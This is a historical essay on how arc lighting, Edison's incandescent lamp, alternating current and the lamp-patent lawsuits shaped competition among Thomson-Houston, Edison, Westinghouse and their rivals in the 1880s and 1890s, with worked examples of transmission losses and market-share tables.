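
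Thomson was good at working within these limits. An engineer who joined him in 1884 recalled that Thomson would listen to an idea and immediately point out whose patent it infringed. He would then sketch a way around the patent on an old envelope and tell the engineer to build it.

Thomson also patented an improvement in 1881, a regulator that automatically adjusted the dynamo's voltage to keep the current steady. Lamps wired in series all carry the same current, and switching a few off lowers the resistance of the loop, which raises the current through the others unless the dynamo lowers its voltage. A court upheld the patent in 1888. Coffin's lawyers then sued other makers of arc lights vigorously, which Carlson believes hastened the decline of several that were already in trouble.

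However, the patent cannot explain Thomson-Houston's early growth, because the number of local companies using its arc lights had already risen from five in 1883 to 171 in 1887, the year before the ruling. A continuing technical advantage cannot explain it either, since Fleck finds that the company made no major improvements to its arc system after 1883. By the mid-1880s there were nearly fifty makers of arc lights, and the design had stabilized.

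Unlike its rivals, Thomson-Houston organized its business around central stations. Even a small system with four to six arc lights cost between $3,000 and $5,000, which few shops or factories could afford. A central station could spread the cost across many customers and was likely to buy more equipment as its business grew. By 1891 isolated plants accounted for at most a tenth of the company's arc-lighting business.

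Most towns had no lighting company to sell to, so Coffin's salesmen helped set one up. They found local investors, got permission from the city government and organized the new company. The factory in Lynn then sent an engineer to install the machines. Coffin opened district offices in the main cities, beginning with Chicago in 1885, and accepted bonds from the new lighting companies as partial payment.

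Central stations used Brush's equipment before Coffin adopted the idea. It ran the San Francisco station in 1879, and Brush lamps were lighting Broadway before Thomson-Houston existed under that name. Thomson-Houston copied Brush's way of doing business as well as its product, and then built a larger organization to carry it out. In early 1891, 669 central stations had Thomson-Houston equipment and 199 had Brush's, although the first figure probably includes stations that supplied incandescent lamps.

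By that time Thomson-Houston owned its old rival, Brush Electric. It had bought the company when a long fight over arc-lighting patents seemed likely, according to Bright. It paid $3 million, out of the roughly $4 million that Carlson estimates it spent on eight electrical companies between 1888 and 1891. Fleck believes one motive was to gain factory space, because the Lynn plant was running day and night. Carlson doubts this because most of the purchased factories closed. He thinks Coffin wanted market share and patents. Coffin also gained several inventors, who were soon designing products for Thomson-Houston.

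In 1895 a court found the regulator patent invalid after all, in a case against Western Electric. By then Thomson-Houston had bought most of the important arc-lighting firms and become part of General Electric.

A comparison with Britain suggests that the spread of arc lighting depended heavily on customers. Brush's system was on sale there from about 1880 and caused a stock-market boom in 1882, but Shiman finds only 700 arc lights on British streets in 1890, compared with 235,000 arc lights of all kinds in the United States. Shiman points out that cheap gas, which historians have often blamed, was only part of the reason. Gas cost about 65 cents per thousand cubic feet in Britain in 1883 and $2 or more in many large American cities. But most American cities seem to have paid 5 to 40 percent more for arc lighting than for gas because it was so much brighter, whereas many British cities tried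 arc lighting in 1882 and went back to gas.

### Why lamps needed high resistance and a high vacuum

By 1877 inventors had been trying to make incandescent lamps for decades, using sealed glass bulbs, vacuums, platinum wires and carbon. Bright concludes that the only important new feature of Edison's lamp was the form of the carbon. Edison used a long, thin filament with high resistance, while earlier inventors had used thicker rods or strips. His rivals therefore needed to change only one part of a device they already knew well.

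The resistance of a filament is

R = ρL / A

where ρ depends on the material, L is the length and A is the area of the cross-section. Making the filament longer or thinner raises its resistance. The power it turns into heat and light is I²R, so a lamp with higher resistance can reach the same power with less current.

Suppose a lamp needs 100 watts. It takes 10 amperes at 10 volts if its resistance is 1 ohm, or 1 ampere at 100 volts if its resistance is 100 ohms. A thousand lamps in parallel would draw 10,000 amperes from the mains in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Since the loss in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, the same mains would waste a hundred times as much power with the low-resistance lamps. The supplier would need far more copper to avoid that loss.

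Edison was the first inventor to work out the cost of wiring a whole city, and the calculation convinced him that his lamps needed high resistance. Almost all the other leading electricians disagreed, partly because thick, low-resistance filaments were stronger and easier to make. For several years most of his competitors sold lamps for 40 to 70 volts, while Edison chose about 110.

A thin filament also needs a very good vacuum. Hot carbon burns in any oxygen left in the bulb, and slowly evaporates even without it. Nitrogen in the bulb stops the burning but carries heat away from the filament, so a small carbon lamp gives less light for the same power. Hermann Sprengel, a German chemist in England, invented a much better vacuum pump in 1865, and William Crookes worked out how to use it on glass bulbs in 1875.

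Even then, gas trapped in the glass and filament escaped while the lamp was running and spoiled the vacuum. In about 1879, Edison and Swan both solved this by heating the lamp while the pump was still attached, which drove out the gas before they sealed the bulb. Edison discovered this with platinum and Swan with carbon. Some writers at the time believed that Swan had simply applied Edison's result, but Bright found no support for this in other accounts.

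### How rivals arrived at Edison's design

Edison took up electric lighting seriously in the summer of 1878, later than the other main inventors. That September he told the *New York Tribune*, "I believe I can catch up to them now." He had about twenty skilled assistants, and in October his backers formed a company with $300,000 in capital. But Sawyer had so little money that he depended on Albon Man, a Brooklyn lawyer, to pay for his experiments.

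Despite his resources, Edison made the mistake of rejecting carbon. In November 1878 he announced that it would not work, two days after Sawyer said he had abandoned platinum a year earlier. Edison returned to carbon in the autumn of 1879. His team baked cotton sewing thread until only the carbon remained, and in a test that began on October 19 it glowed for almost two days. Some of the lamps they made next, with carbonized cardboard filaments, lasted 170 hours.

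On December 21, 1879, the *New York Herald* printed the complete technical details of Edison's system. According to Fleck, this was earlier than Edison had intended and gave other inventors time to develop their own systems while he finished his. His Pearl Street station opened in September 1882, more than two years and eight months later.

The article may have mattered less for the lamp than for the rest of the system. Edison's American patent on the filament lamp was issued on January 27, 1880, so rivals could have read about the lamp five weeks later anyway. Lamps were also on sale long before Pearl Street opened. The first commercial installation, with 115 lamps, went into the *Columbia* in May 1880. Still, all four of Edison's main rivals changed their designs after his announcement, and all ended up using a carbon filament in a vacuum.

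| Inventor | Lamp before Edison's announcement | Commercial lamp | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiram Maxim | Graphite rod in hydrocarbon vapor | Cardboard filament in a vacuum | Autumn 1880 |
| Joseph Swan | Slender carbon rod in a vacuum | Carbon filament in a vacuum, later made from treated cotton thread | 1880 |
| St. George Lane-Fox | Platinum-iridium wire in nitrogen or air | Grass-fiber filament in a vacuum | Early 1880s |
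| William Sawyer and Albon Man | Thick carbon rod in nitrogen | Edison-type filament, made by Consolidated Electric Light | 1882 |

Maxim was the quickest. His employer, the United States Electric Lighting Company, installed about 50 lamps in the reading rooms of New York's Safe Deposit Company only a few months after the *Columbia* installation. Francis Jehl, one of Edison's original assistants, claimed that Maxim could make a satisfactory lamp only after Edison had explained the whole process to him and Maxim had hired away one of Edison's best men. Jehl was not neutral, but Bright thinks the two lamps were similar enough for the story to be true.

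Edison's lamp was ahead overall, but Maxim's had better-treated filaments. A carbon filament always has some thin spots, which have higher resistance and get hotter than the rest. When the filament is heated in hydrocarbon vapor, the vapor breaks down at the hottest spots and deposits carbon there until the resistance is even along its length. Sawyer and Man patented this process, known as flashing, in January 1879. Lane-Fox obtained a British patent on it in March, apparently without knowing of their work, and Maxim patented his own version in 1880. Most of the other leading makers later gained the right to use flashing through mergers, licenses or the purchase of a patent, but Edison did not.

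Swan's case is the most disputed. His supporters said that he had successfully demonstrated carbon lamps in December 1878, ten months before Edison's cotton-thread test, and again in the summer of 1879. Bright accepts that Swan was Edison's closest competitor, but concludes that these lamps wore out too quickly to sell and that Swan changed from a rod to a filament only after Edison's success became known. Swan did not make his results public until June 1880. He may have been the first to demonstrate a carbon lamp in a good vacuum, but Edison was several months ahead in developing a high-resistance lamp that lasted long enough to sell.

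Sawyer was the slowest to change his mind. He and Man had tried carbonized paper in 1878, before Edison, but Sawyer insisted on thick carbons with low resistance. He kept defending them for several years after anyone could read how Edison's lamp worked.

Larger companies often entered the lamp business by buying rights to existing patents. Brush Electric acquired the American rights to Lane-Fox's patents in 1883, found that the lamp did not work well and switched to one like Swan's. Thomson-Houston brought out a lamp in 1884 under a license from Consolidated Electric Light, in which it owned a controlling share.

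To compete for central stations, though, companies needed a complete system as well as a good lamp. Edison had one, and many competitors had to develop, copy or buy the parts they lacked. Coffin asked Thomson for a complete incandescent system in 1883, but Thomson-Houston did not install its first incandescent plants until 1885. That was five years after the *Columbia* and almost three after Pearl Street opened, compared with a lag of about five months for Maxim's lamp alone.

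### Lamps in use by 1891

The Edison companies kept a large share of the market for several years after others had learned to make the lamp. By their own count, they had installed more than 330,000 lamps in the United States by October 1886, compared with 84,600 for all their competitors together, which would give Edison about 80 percent. Bright puts Edison's share of lamp production in 1885 at about three-quarters, which is consistent with this.

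About twenty more companies started making lamps in the second half of the 1880s. Most sold only lamps, for use in other companies' systems. A few thousand dollars was enough to start, and one good engineer could bring almost all the necessary knowledge. The Edison companies filed their first infringement suits in 1885, but the courts did not settle the main one until 1892. A standard 16-candlepower lamp cost $1.00 until 1886 and 50 cents in 1891.

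By 1891 about 3 million incandescent lamps were in use in the United States, according to Fleck. The shares below are calculated from her figures.

| System | Lamps in use, 1891 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edison | Almost 1.3 million | 43 percent |
| Thomson-Houston | About 600,000 | 20 percent |
| Westinghouse | About 500,000 | 17 percent |
| All others | About 600,000 | 20 percent |

Edison was still the largest company, with more than twice as many lamps as Thomson-Houston, but its market share had fallen from about four-fifths to less than half in five years. Its share of new lamp production fell similarly, to 40 percent by 1892.

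According to Carlson's yearly figures, Thomson-Houston had 11,275 incandescent lamps in use in 1887, 281,555 in 1890 and 616,355 in 1891. It therefore reached Edison's 1886 total about four years after Edison did, nearly the same lag in sales as it had behind Brush in arc lighting. Most of its central-station capacity was for alternating current, which the Edison stations did not supply.

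## How alternating current overturned Edison's position

Maxim, Swan and other rivals reduced Edison's lead by making lamps like his. Alternating current weakened his position by letting companies light places that no direct-current station could reach at a reasonable cost, so they did not need to build a better direct-current station than his. Edison's companies remained the largest builders of direct-current stations, but a growing share of customers wanted alternating current.

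### Why distance depended on voltage

Suppose a station sends 100 kilowatts along a line with a resistance of 1 ohm. At 1,000 volts the current is 100 amperes, and the line wastes 100² × 1 watts, or 10 kilowatts. At 10,000 volts the current is 10 amperes, and the line wastes only 0.1 kilowatts. At Edison's 110 volts, this line could not deliver 100 kilowatts, because that would require 909 amperes and 110 volts can drive no more than 110 amperes through 1 ohm. To keep the loss to 10 kilowatts at 110 volts, the supplier would need wire with about 83 times the cross-section.

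Distance makes the problem worse, because a longer line has to be thicker as well. If P is the power, V the voltage, L the distance, ρ the resistivity of copper and f the share of the power that the supplier is willing to lose, a two-wire line needs this volume of copper:

copper = 4ρPL² / (fV²)

Doubling the distance therefore takes four times as much copper. But raising the voltage tenfold lets the supplier send the same power ten times as far with the same amount of copper.

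In 1882 Carl Wilhelm Siemens told the Society of Arts in London that a station could economically serve about a quarter of a mile in every direction, according to the English engineer Hedges's 1888 book *Central-Station Electric Lighting*. If that was the limit at 110 volts, the formula gives about 2.3 miles at 1,000 volts and 23 miles at 10,000 volts. Carlson gives a longer physical limit for direct current in 1885, one or two miles. Even so, a station needed many customers close together to pay for the copper, which ruled out most small towns.

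Some arc-lighting companies tried to get around this by running strings of incandescent lamps on high-voltage direct current. The lamps in a string depended on one another, so customers could not switch them on and off individually. *A warning from the Edison Electric Light Co*, a pamphlet the company issued around the end of 1887, mentions that the Hotel Brunswick in New York had to light several hundred lamps together, hours before it needed them all. Transformers let the supplier use high voltage in the street and low voltage in the house while keeping each lamp independent.

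### How the lead in transmission changed hands

According to Hedges, Lucien Gaulard used a transformer at the Turin exhibition of 1884 to lower the voltage of a current fifty miles from the generator. He and Gibbs connected their transformers in series, so a change in one customer's use affected the others. The engineers at Ganz solved this by connecting theirs in parallel. They had a usable system by August 1884, so Gaulard and Gibbs were ahead for less than a year.

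George Westinghouse started with a Gaulard and Gibbs transformer and a Siemens generator, which had arrived from London by November 1885 (Nishimura 2012, *The rise of the patent department*). Reginald Belfield, an assistant to Gaulard and Gibbs, came with the equipment and joined Westinghouse's staff. Stanley demonstrated his improved system at Great Barrington four months later, in March 1886, which was 19 months after Ganz had a usable system. Westinghouse's engineers redesigned the transformer that summer, and the company installed its first commercial system in Buffalo that November.

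Elihu Thomson could have developed alternating current earlier. In March 1885 he sketched a system that would lower 1,000 volts to 110. When he heard about the Ganz system later that year, he wrote to several people that it duplicated a sketch he had made in 1879. But he regarded alternating current as one of several projects he might take up. Coffin saw the Ganz system on a trip to Europe in 1885, realized that it would suit small towns and urged Thomson to proceed with his own work on alternating current.

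By the end of 1886, Thomson-Houston listed four alternating-current generators in its catalog but had sold none. Coffin's sales staff wanted to know why Westinghouse was already installing equipment. Thomson replied in February 1887 that his workshop was too small for large machines and that he wanted to bring out a complete, reliable system. The factory was too busy filling back orders to help him. Thomson-Houston shipped its first alternating-current machine in May 1887, six months after Westinghouse's Buffalo installation, and installed 22 more systems by the end of the year.

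| Step | Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply through transformers at a distance | Gaulard and Gibbs, 1884 | Ganz, August 1884 | Less than a year |
| Practical transformer system | Ganz, August 1884 | Westinghouse, March 1886 | 19 months |
| Commercial alternating-current system in the United States | Westinghouse, November 1886 | Thomson-Houston, May 1887 | Six months |
| Polyphase transmission | AEG and Oerlikon, 1891 | Westinghouse, 1892; General Electric, 1893 | One to two years |

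### The transformer royalties

Westinghouse had a broad American patent on distribution with transformers in parallel, and the Patent Office had rejected Thomson's competing applications in the fall of 1886. Sources differ on how Westinghouse and Thomson-Houston settled the matter. Fleck reports that Westinghouse sued over a transformer patent and dropped the suit when Thomson-Houston accepted the patent as valid. Thomson-Houston also agreed to pay a royalty on each transformer it sold, based on the transformer's capacity in horsepower. A later agreement set minimum prices and higher royalties for transformers sold in cities of fewer than 10,000 people. Westinghouse also agreed to supply Thomson-Houston with some equipment.

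According to Carlson, Westinghouse and Thomson-Houston exchanged licenses in August 1887, with Thomson-Houston gaining the right to make alternating-current systems and Westinghouse the right to sell Thomson-Houston's arc lights. The exchange ended within two years, when a court ruled the Westinghouse patent invalid. Both accounts draw on the same earlier history of the industry, so they may describe parts of a single arrangement.

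In either version, the patent brought Westinghouse some benefit but did not keep its main rival out. The higher royalties for small cities would have hurt Thomson-Houston most where alternating current had the greatest advantage. Meanwhile, Thomson prepared for the agreement to end. In 1888 he applied for patents on the most efficient transformer designs he could find, so that Thomson-Houston would own the best ways of applying the general principle even if Westinghouse kept its rights to it.

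### Motors, Frankfurt and Niagara

Early alternating-current systems had no good motor, so their operators could sell light but very little mechanical power. A direct-current motor needs a commutator, a rotating switch that keeps reversing the current in the motor's coils and tends to wear out. According to Wise's *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (2024), Nikola Tesla and the Italian physicist Galileo Ferraris independently invented a motor without a commutator in 1886 and 1887. It runs on polyphase current, two or three alternating currents timed so that their peaks follow one another. Together, these currents produce a rotating magnetic field that pulls the moving part of the motor around with it.

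Westinghouse bought Tesla's patents because he thought his company could not risk letting anyone else own them. His engineers failed to turn the invention into a practical product, and he suspended the work in 1890, when he was short of money. By then AEG in Germany and Oerlikon in Switzerland had built the first really useful induction motors. In 1891 the two companies sent polyphase power 111 miles from a waterfall at Lauffen to an exhibition in Frankfurt, at a time when most transmission lines were less than five miles long. At the exhibition, the power drove the most powerful induction motors yet shown.

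The American companies responded quickly. Thomson-Houston's engineering chief, Wilbur Rice, visited the exhibition, and the company hired a Swedish engineer, Ernst Danielson, to bring over what the Europeans had learned. Westinghouse resumed work and had a full two-phase system in 1892. In 1893 the newly merged General Electric installed the first commercial polyphase system in the United States, at Redlands, California. Much of the credit belongs to the customer's engineer, Almarin Decker, who insisted on polyphase current and drew up the initial design. These projects used the same kind of technology as the Frankfurt line, but over shorter distances.

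The largest contract was for Niagara Falls. The Cataract Construction Company raised $2 million in 1890 to generate power there and send some of it 22 miles to Buffalo. It considered compressed air, water pressure and moving cables before choosing polyphase current in May 1893. Its president, Edward Adams, first invited one of the engineers behind the Frankfurt line to set up a factory at Niagara and, when that failed, asked the European companies Oerlikon and AEG for bids. They had the best record in the world, but they lost the contract because a 40 percent tariff and 10 percent for transport made their machines too expensive. Adams then went to the American companies.

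Westinghouse won the order for the generators, which began supplying power in April 1895, about four years after the Frankfurt demonstration. General Electric was behind at the time of the bidding. In 1893 copies of Westinghouse blueprints turned up in an office at General Electric's Lynn works. A Westinghouse spokesman said someone had stolen them from Pittsburgh, and the trial ended in a hung jury. Losing the generator order did General Electric little lasting harm, because Adams's company wanted two competing suppliers and soon gave it other contracts, including the 10,000-volt line to Buffalo.

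### The three American companies in 1891

Fleck's figures for 1891 show how far alternating current had spread in the United States before either Redlands or Niagara. Lighting capacity is the number of 16-candlepower lamps the central stations could supply.

| 1891 | Westinghouse | Edison General Electric | Thomson-Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $5.0 million | $10.9 million | $10.3 million |
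| Employees | 1,300 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Alternating-current stations | 350 | None | 500 |
| Direct-current stations | Negligible | 400 | 100 |
| Alternating-current capacity | 700,000 lamps | None | 520,000 lamps |
| Direct-current capacity | Negligible | 750,000 lamps | 82,000 lamps |

Edison General Electric still led the business it had started, with 90 percent of the three companies' direct-current capacity. But it had only 37 percent of their total capacity, because 59 percent of the total was alternating current, less than five years after Westinghouse's first commercial installation.

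Thomson-Houston had more alternating-current stations than Westinghouse but less capacity. Its average station could supply about 1,040 lamps, compared with 2,000 for Westinghouse. The difference probably reflects the customers that Coffin's salesmen already had. Thomson-Houston sold its first systems in places such as New Rochelle, New York, and Putnam, Connecticut, which were too sparsely populated to justify a direct-current system. According to Carlson, about 500 of the local companies using its equipment ran both arc and incandescent lights by about 1891. A town that already had Thomson-Houston street lamps could add indoor lighting from the same supplier.

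The station counts are approximate. A trade journal's list from February 1891, which Carlson reproduces, gives Westinghouse 323 stations and Edison 202. That Edison figure is about half of Fleck's, and the two counts may be based on different definitions of a station.

Edison General Electric had the highest sales of the three companies in 1891 and made a profit of about $2.1 million. Its stations could supply 750,000 lamps, but almost 1.3 million Edison lamps were in use, so roughly half a million must have been in isolated plants. The company had also equipped 180 street railways, which ran on direct current. Alternating current accounted for much of the growth in central stations, but Edison General Electric had kept its existing customers.

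### Why Edison's company resisted

Thomson-Houston followed Westinghouse into the market after only six months, so the difficulty of the technology cannot explain why Edison's company had no alternating-current stations in 1891. Wise finds that the company was just beginning to research alternating current in 1890.

The company gave its engineering reasons in the 1887 pamphlet. It told investors to look for a system that could supply power, heat and other services as well as light, and argued that alternating current had no economical motor and was useless for electroplating. It also said that alternating current interfered with telephones, and that its generators could not share a circuit, so one breakdown could put out every lamp on the circuit. The company also calculated how much power each system would lose between the steam engine and the lamps.

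| Loss, in percent | Edison's direct current | Westinghouse's alternating current |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Street conductors | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Transformers | None | 4.8 |
| Total | 14.7 | 35.3 |

Nearly all of Edison's 20.6-point advantage came from the generators. With equally efficient ones, the difference would have been only 0.6 points, and the alternating-current station would have needed much less copper. The company had a better argument about transformers, which draw some power all night whether or not anyone is using a lamp. Hedges reports that a typical station's average daily output was less than a third of its capacity, so this constant loss mattered. However, the calculation assumed that both systems served the same customers, so it left out the towns and suburbs that only alternating current could reach.

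Some of these objections were correct in 1887 but were soon out of date. Oliver Shallenberger developed a meter for Westinghouse, and AEG and Oerlikon had good motors by 1890. An engineer at Edison's company could reasonably have rejected alternating current in 1887, but the same decision is harder to defend three years later.

Safety was a real concern as well as a useful sales argument. Carlson writes that the dispute became heated in 1888, once it was clear that alternating current could serve small cities and that Edison's company could not compete there. The timing suggests a commercial motive, although the company had already mentioned deaths in the 1887 pamphlet. Thomson, who had no reason to help Edison, was also worried. He had designed fuses and a ground connection that would carry high voltage away from the house wiring if a transformer failed. But many lighting companies left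 out safety devices to save money, used poorly insulated wire and employed careless linemen.

In October 1889, after a telephone wire fell across 1,000-volt lines in New York, Coffin asked Thomson to write an article on how to make electricity safe. Thomson refused to defend such poor installation work. When Coffin pressed him, Thomson wrote that he felt like quitting. Thomson-Houston therefore stayed out of the public argument and kept selling alternating-current equipment.

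Edison's companies also had an installed base to protect. Their stations, meters and motors used direct current, and alternating current could not simply replace it in the same network. Selling alternating current would have undercut the claims Edison's salesmen were making for direct current. Street railways were also creating new demand for direct current, which gave the companies another reason to wait.

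AEG's history suggests that an installed base of direct-current equipment was not enough to keep a company from adopting alternating current. AEG began by selling Edison's kind of lighting, but by 1891 it was one of the two companies behind the alternating-current line to Frankfurt. Thomson-Houston sold both systems, and Coffin did not care which one a customer preferred.

Management problems may have added to the delay. According to Carlson, Edison General Electric was weak in product development because Edison expected the company to pay for his laboratory but refused to work only on the products it needed. The financier Henry Villard put most of the company's resources into trying to control electric utilities, which left little money for improving the factory.

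There is less evidence that pride contributed to the resistance to alternating current. The Edison Electric Light Company wrote with contempt about its competitors, calling them "Cheap Johns" and "the Apostles of Parsimony." But it was trying to win customers and discourage patent infringement, so its tone is a poor guide to what its managers believed. Its existing business and a technical judgment that soon became outdated explain most of the resistance.

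### How the rotary converter joined the two systems

Some customers still needed direct current after polyphase transmission succeeded. The first customer for Niagara's new power, in June 1895, was the Pittsburgh Reduction Company, which needed direct current to make aluminum. Buffalo's street railways needed it too. Older city networks also had direct-current motors and meters, which would not work if the supplier switched to alternating current.

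The rotary converter solved this problem. An ordinary direct-current dynamo produces alternating current in its rotating coils, and a commutator on the shaft turns it into direct current. A rotary converter adds metal rings to the same coils and commutator so that alternating current can enter. This current keeps the machine turning in step with the supply, like a motor, while the commutator delivers direct current. One machine therefore replaces a separate motor and generator. *Power distribution for electric railroads* calls it by far the best way to get direct current for railways from a polyphase supply.

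In *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, the economists David and Bunn (1991) argue that the rotary converter helped alternating current expand and displace direct current in the American power industry between 1890 and 1910. The converter is their main example of a gateway technology, one that connects otherwise incompatible parts of a network.

The converter also made the change less costly for companies that owned direct-current networks. Without it, a city lighting company that wanted cheap power from a distant waterfall would have had to replace much of its customers' equipment at once. The company could instead install converters near its customers to feed the old mains, and shut down its steam-driven dynamos when it was ready. This let it keep its customers and its expensive underground copper cables.

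This protected the local lighting companies more than Edison's manufacturing business, because a city that bought converters did not need another direct-current power plant. But the manufacturer also had a stake in the local companies because, as Wise explains, it had accepted their stock as partial payment for equipment. The stock was more likely to keep its value if those companies survived the change.

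General Electric also gained from owning the basic patent on the converter. In 1887 an independent inventor, Charles Bradley, had thought of combining the motor and generator. His attorney considered the idea too obvious to patent, but the attorney's law partner applied anyway and got the patent. Thomson-Houston acquired Bradley's patents in 1890, and they passed to General Electric in the merger. When Benjamin Lamme of Westinghouse later designed better converters, he found that a competitor owned the rights. Westinghouse was ahead in polyphase power but needed General Electric's patent to connect it to the old direct-current networks. The two companies had several such conflicts before they agreed to share patents in 1896.

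## What Edison's lamp patent did and did not protect

Edison's lamp patent gave his companies little protection for most of its term. The Patent Office granted US patent 223,898 on January 27, 1880, but rivals sold similar lamps for more than twelve years before a court order closed any of their factories. By then Edison's share of American lamp production had fallen to 40 percent, and the patent had about two years left.

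### Why enforcement started so late

At first the Edison Electric Light Company chose not to sue. Its directors reported in October 1883 that competing lamp makers were too weak to justify the expense, and that the company could hold its patents in reserve. In May 1885 it sued the United States Electric Lighting Company, which had employed Maxim and was its largest rival in incandescent lighting. Katznelson and Howells, in *Inventing-around Edison's incandescent lamp patent* (2012), found that the first complaint concerned only sockets and lamp plugs. The company added the filament patent in June 1886.

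The case was not heard until 1889, and that year Edison nearly lost his American patent for an unrelated reason. Under American law at the time, a patent ended when an earlier foreign patent on the same invention ended. Edison's Canadian patent was about two months older than his American one. In February 1889 a Canadian official declared the Canadian patent invalid because Edison's side had not followed Canada's rules on manufacturing and imports. According to Bright, the American patent would probably have become void too if a Canadian minister had not reheard the matter and reversed the decision.

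Judge William Wallace ruled for Edison in July 1891. The losing company appealed and could keep selling lamps in the meantime if it kept an account of its sales. The Second Circuit upheld the ruling in October 1892 in *Edison Electric Light Co. v. United States Electric Lighting Co.* It also had to decide how long Edison's Canadian patent lasted, because the American patent would expire with it. Canada had granted the patent for five years and then extended it by ten. The court treated this as a single fifteen-year term, so the American patent lasted until November 1894. It would have ended in 1884 if the judges had counted only the first five years, and in January 1897 if it had not been tied to the Canadian patent.

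| Date | Event | Time left on the patent |
|---|---|---|
| January 27, 1880 | The Patent Office grants the patent | 14 years 10 months |
| June 11, 1886 | Edison's company adds it to the lawsuit | 8 years 5 months |
| July 14, 1891 | Judge Wallace upholds it | 3 years 4 months |
| October 4, 1892 | The appeal court agrees | 2 years 1 month |
| February 18, 1893 | A Boston judge grants an injunction against the Beacon company | 1 year 9 months |
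| November 17, 1894 | The patent expires | None |

Edison's side could therefore enforce the patent against the whole industry for only about a seventh of its life. Bright estimates that the Edison company and its successors spent about $2 million between 1885 and 1901 on more than two hundred suits over lamp and lighting patents.

General Electric owned the patent by the time of the appeal ruling. Competitors expected to pay a royalty and carry on, but General Electric's managers soon decided to refuse licenses and try to win back the market. Within a short time, injunctions had closed the lamp factories of the Sawyer-Man, Perkins, Mather and Sunbeam companies, and other makers shut down without waiting to be sued. Sawyer-Man objected that Edison had waited too long to sue, but the Second Circuit rejected this defense in *Edison Electric Light Co. v. Sawyer-Man Electric Co.* (1892) because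 the 1885 suit against the United States company was timely.

Beacon, a Boston lamp maker, tried a different defense, using sworn statements from Henry Goebel, a German watchmaker in New York who said he had been making carbon-filament lamps since the 1850s. About forty relatives, friends and acquaintances supported his story. Judge Colt of the Massachusetts circuit court found the story hard to believe in *Edison Electric Light Co. v. Beacon Vacuum Pump & Electrical Co.* (1893). Goebel had tried to sell his inventions in 1882, when a good lamp from before Edison's time would have been worth a fortune, but he could not show anyone such a lamp.

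A judge in St. Louis found the same story plausible enough to refuse an injunction against the Columbia company. An appeals court later reversed him, but Columbia had kept making lamps until then. The patent had so little time left that even a defense that eventually failed could be worth the legal fees.

### What claim 2 covered

The claims at the end of a patent define what other people may not make. Edison's patent had four, and only one was much use against competitors. Judge Wallace explained why in *Edison Electric Light Co. v. United States Electric Lighting Co.* (1891). Claim 1 covered a carbon filament of high resistance, but only if the maker joined it to the wires by Edison's method, with a paste of tar and lampblack baked hard in place. The United States company used small clamps instead, so it did not infringe claim 1. Claim 3 required a coiled filament, and claim 4 covered the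 joining method itself.

Claim 2 covered a combination of four elements:

- a carbon filament
- a bulb made entirely of glass
- conductors that pass through the glass
- a bulb from which the air has been exhausted

A lamp infringed only if it had all four elements. The claim did not mention high resistance, which was Edison's most important idea, but Wallace took the word "filament" to mean something much thinner than earlier inventors had used. The thinnest carbon rods before Edison were about a millimeter across, and Wallace said their cross-section was fifty times that of Edison's carbon wire.

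The claim included the all-glass bulb because a thin filament lasts only in a very good vacuum. Earlier inventors had built bulbs that could be opened to replace the carbon, but these leaked. Edison melted the glass shut around platinum wires, which expand at nearly the same rate as glass, so the seal held as the lamp heated and cooled.

On appeal, the main issue was whether this combination was inventive enough to deserve a patent. Edison had already patented a platinum lamp in a sealed glass bulb in France in May 1879, and the defendant argued that replacing the platinum with carbon was not inventive. The Second Circuit disagreed. Everyone knew that carbon wore away in a lamp, and nothing in earlier work suggested that a thinner piece would last longer. Edison had discovered that the air left in the bulb wore the carbon away as it passed over the hot surface, so even a thread could survive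 in a good enough vacuum.

### How rivals tried to avoid each element

A design-around is a product that does the same job as a patented one while avoiding the patent's claims. Once the courts had settled what claim 2 meant, a competitor could look for a lamp that lacked any one of the claim's elements.

| Element of claim 2 | Attempt to avoid it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon filament | Filaments of iridium, metal oxides or coated platinum | No commercial success before 1894 |
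| Bulb made entirely of glass | Westinghouse's stopper lamp; Beacon's cement seal | Both stayed on sale |
| Conductors passing through the glass | Pollard's film of powdered silver | Injunction, June 1894 |
| Air exhausted from the bulb | Waring's bromine-filled lamp | Injunction, 1894 |

The two lamps failed in court because of the claim's exact wording. Edward Pollard's lamp, which several companies made, replaced the platinum wires with a film of powdered silver fused into the glass. But the claim was worded to cover "conductors," not wires, and the silver conducted current through the glass. John Waring argued that his lamp had no vacuum because it contained bromine at low pressure. The court answered that he pumped out the air before he let in the bromine, and the claim required nothing more. The injunction against Pollard's lamp came only five months before the patent expired.

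Westinghouse had the most to lose, because it owned both the United States and Sawyer-Man companies and had a contract to light the Chicago World's Fair, opening in May 1893. It also owned Sawyer and Man's old patents on a lamp with a separate stopper in the neck of the bulb. The bulb was therefore not all glass, and the wires ran through the stopper instead of through the glass. George Westinghouse applied for a patent on an improved version in August 1892, and the company began selling it on October 6, two days after the appeal ruling. It made about 250,000 of these lamps for the fair.

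Beacon sealed its bulbs with cement instead of glass, and used a mica shield to keep the cement cool. It began selling the new lamp in 1893, after its defense based on Goebel's story had failed in court.

The stopper lamp leaked more than Edison's and did not last as long, but its seal worked with iron wires, which were much cheaper than platinum. Westinghouse could also take out the stopper, replace a burned-out filament and reuse the bulb. In January 1893 it offered a rebate on used lamps that brought the price of a replacement down to 17 cents. Katznelson and Howells put the most economical life of its later stopper lamps at about 250 hours, while Edison's burned out after 800 to 1,200. At these figures, the stopper lamps needed for a thousand hours of light cost 68 cents, compared with about 66 cents for Edison lamps priced at 52.5 cents and lasting 800 hours.

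The cost of electricity mattered more than either price, because the power a lamp used over its life cost more than ten times as much as the lamp. A filament that used 10 percent less power saved at least the price of the lamp. Westinghouse had the rights to flashing, a treatment that evened out thin spots in the carbon, and one estimate from 1894 put the efficiency gain at more than 30 percent. General Electric could not use the process until its patent expired in 1893. At least two of General Electric's local licensees wrote that year to warn that customers were satisfied with the Westinghouse lamp.

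The stopper lamp was good enough to keep Westinghouse in business, but the company went back to sealed glass bulbs as soon as Edison's patent expired because they held the vacuum better.

Companies also looked for a non-carbon filament, which would have avoided all four claims. Thomson-Houston brought the German inventor Rudolf Langhans to America in 1889 to work on metal oxides. Westinghouse hired Alexander Lodyguine, who in January 1893 applied for a patent on platinum wires coated with tungsten and other metals. Neither produced a lamp that sold. When tungsten lamps succeeded in the next century, General Electric held the important patents.

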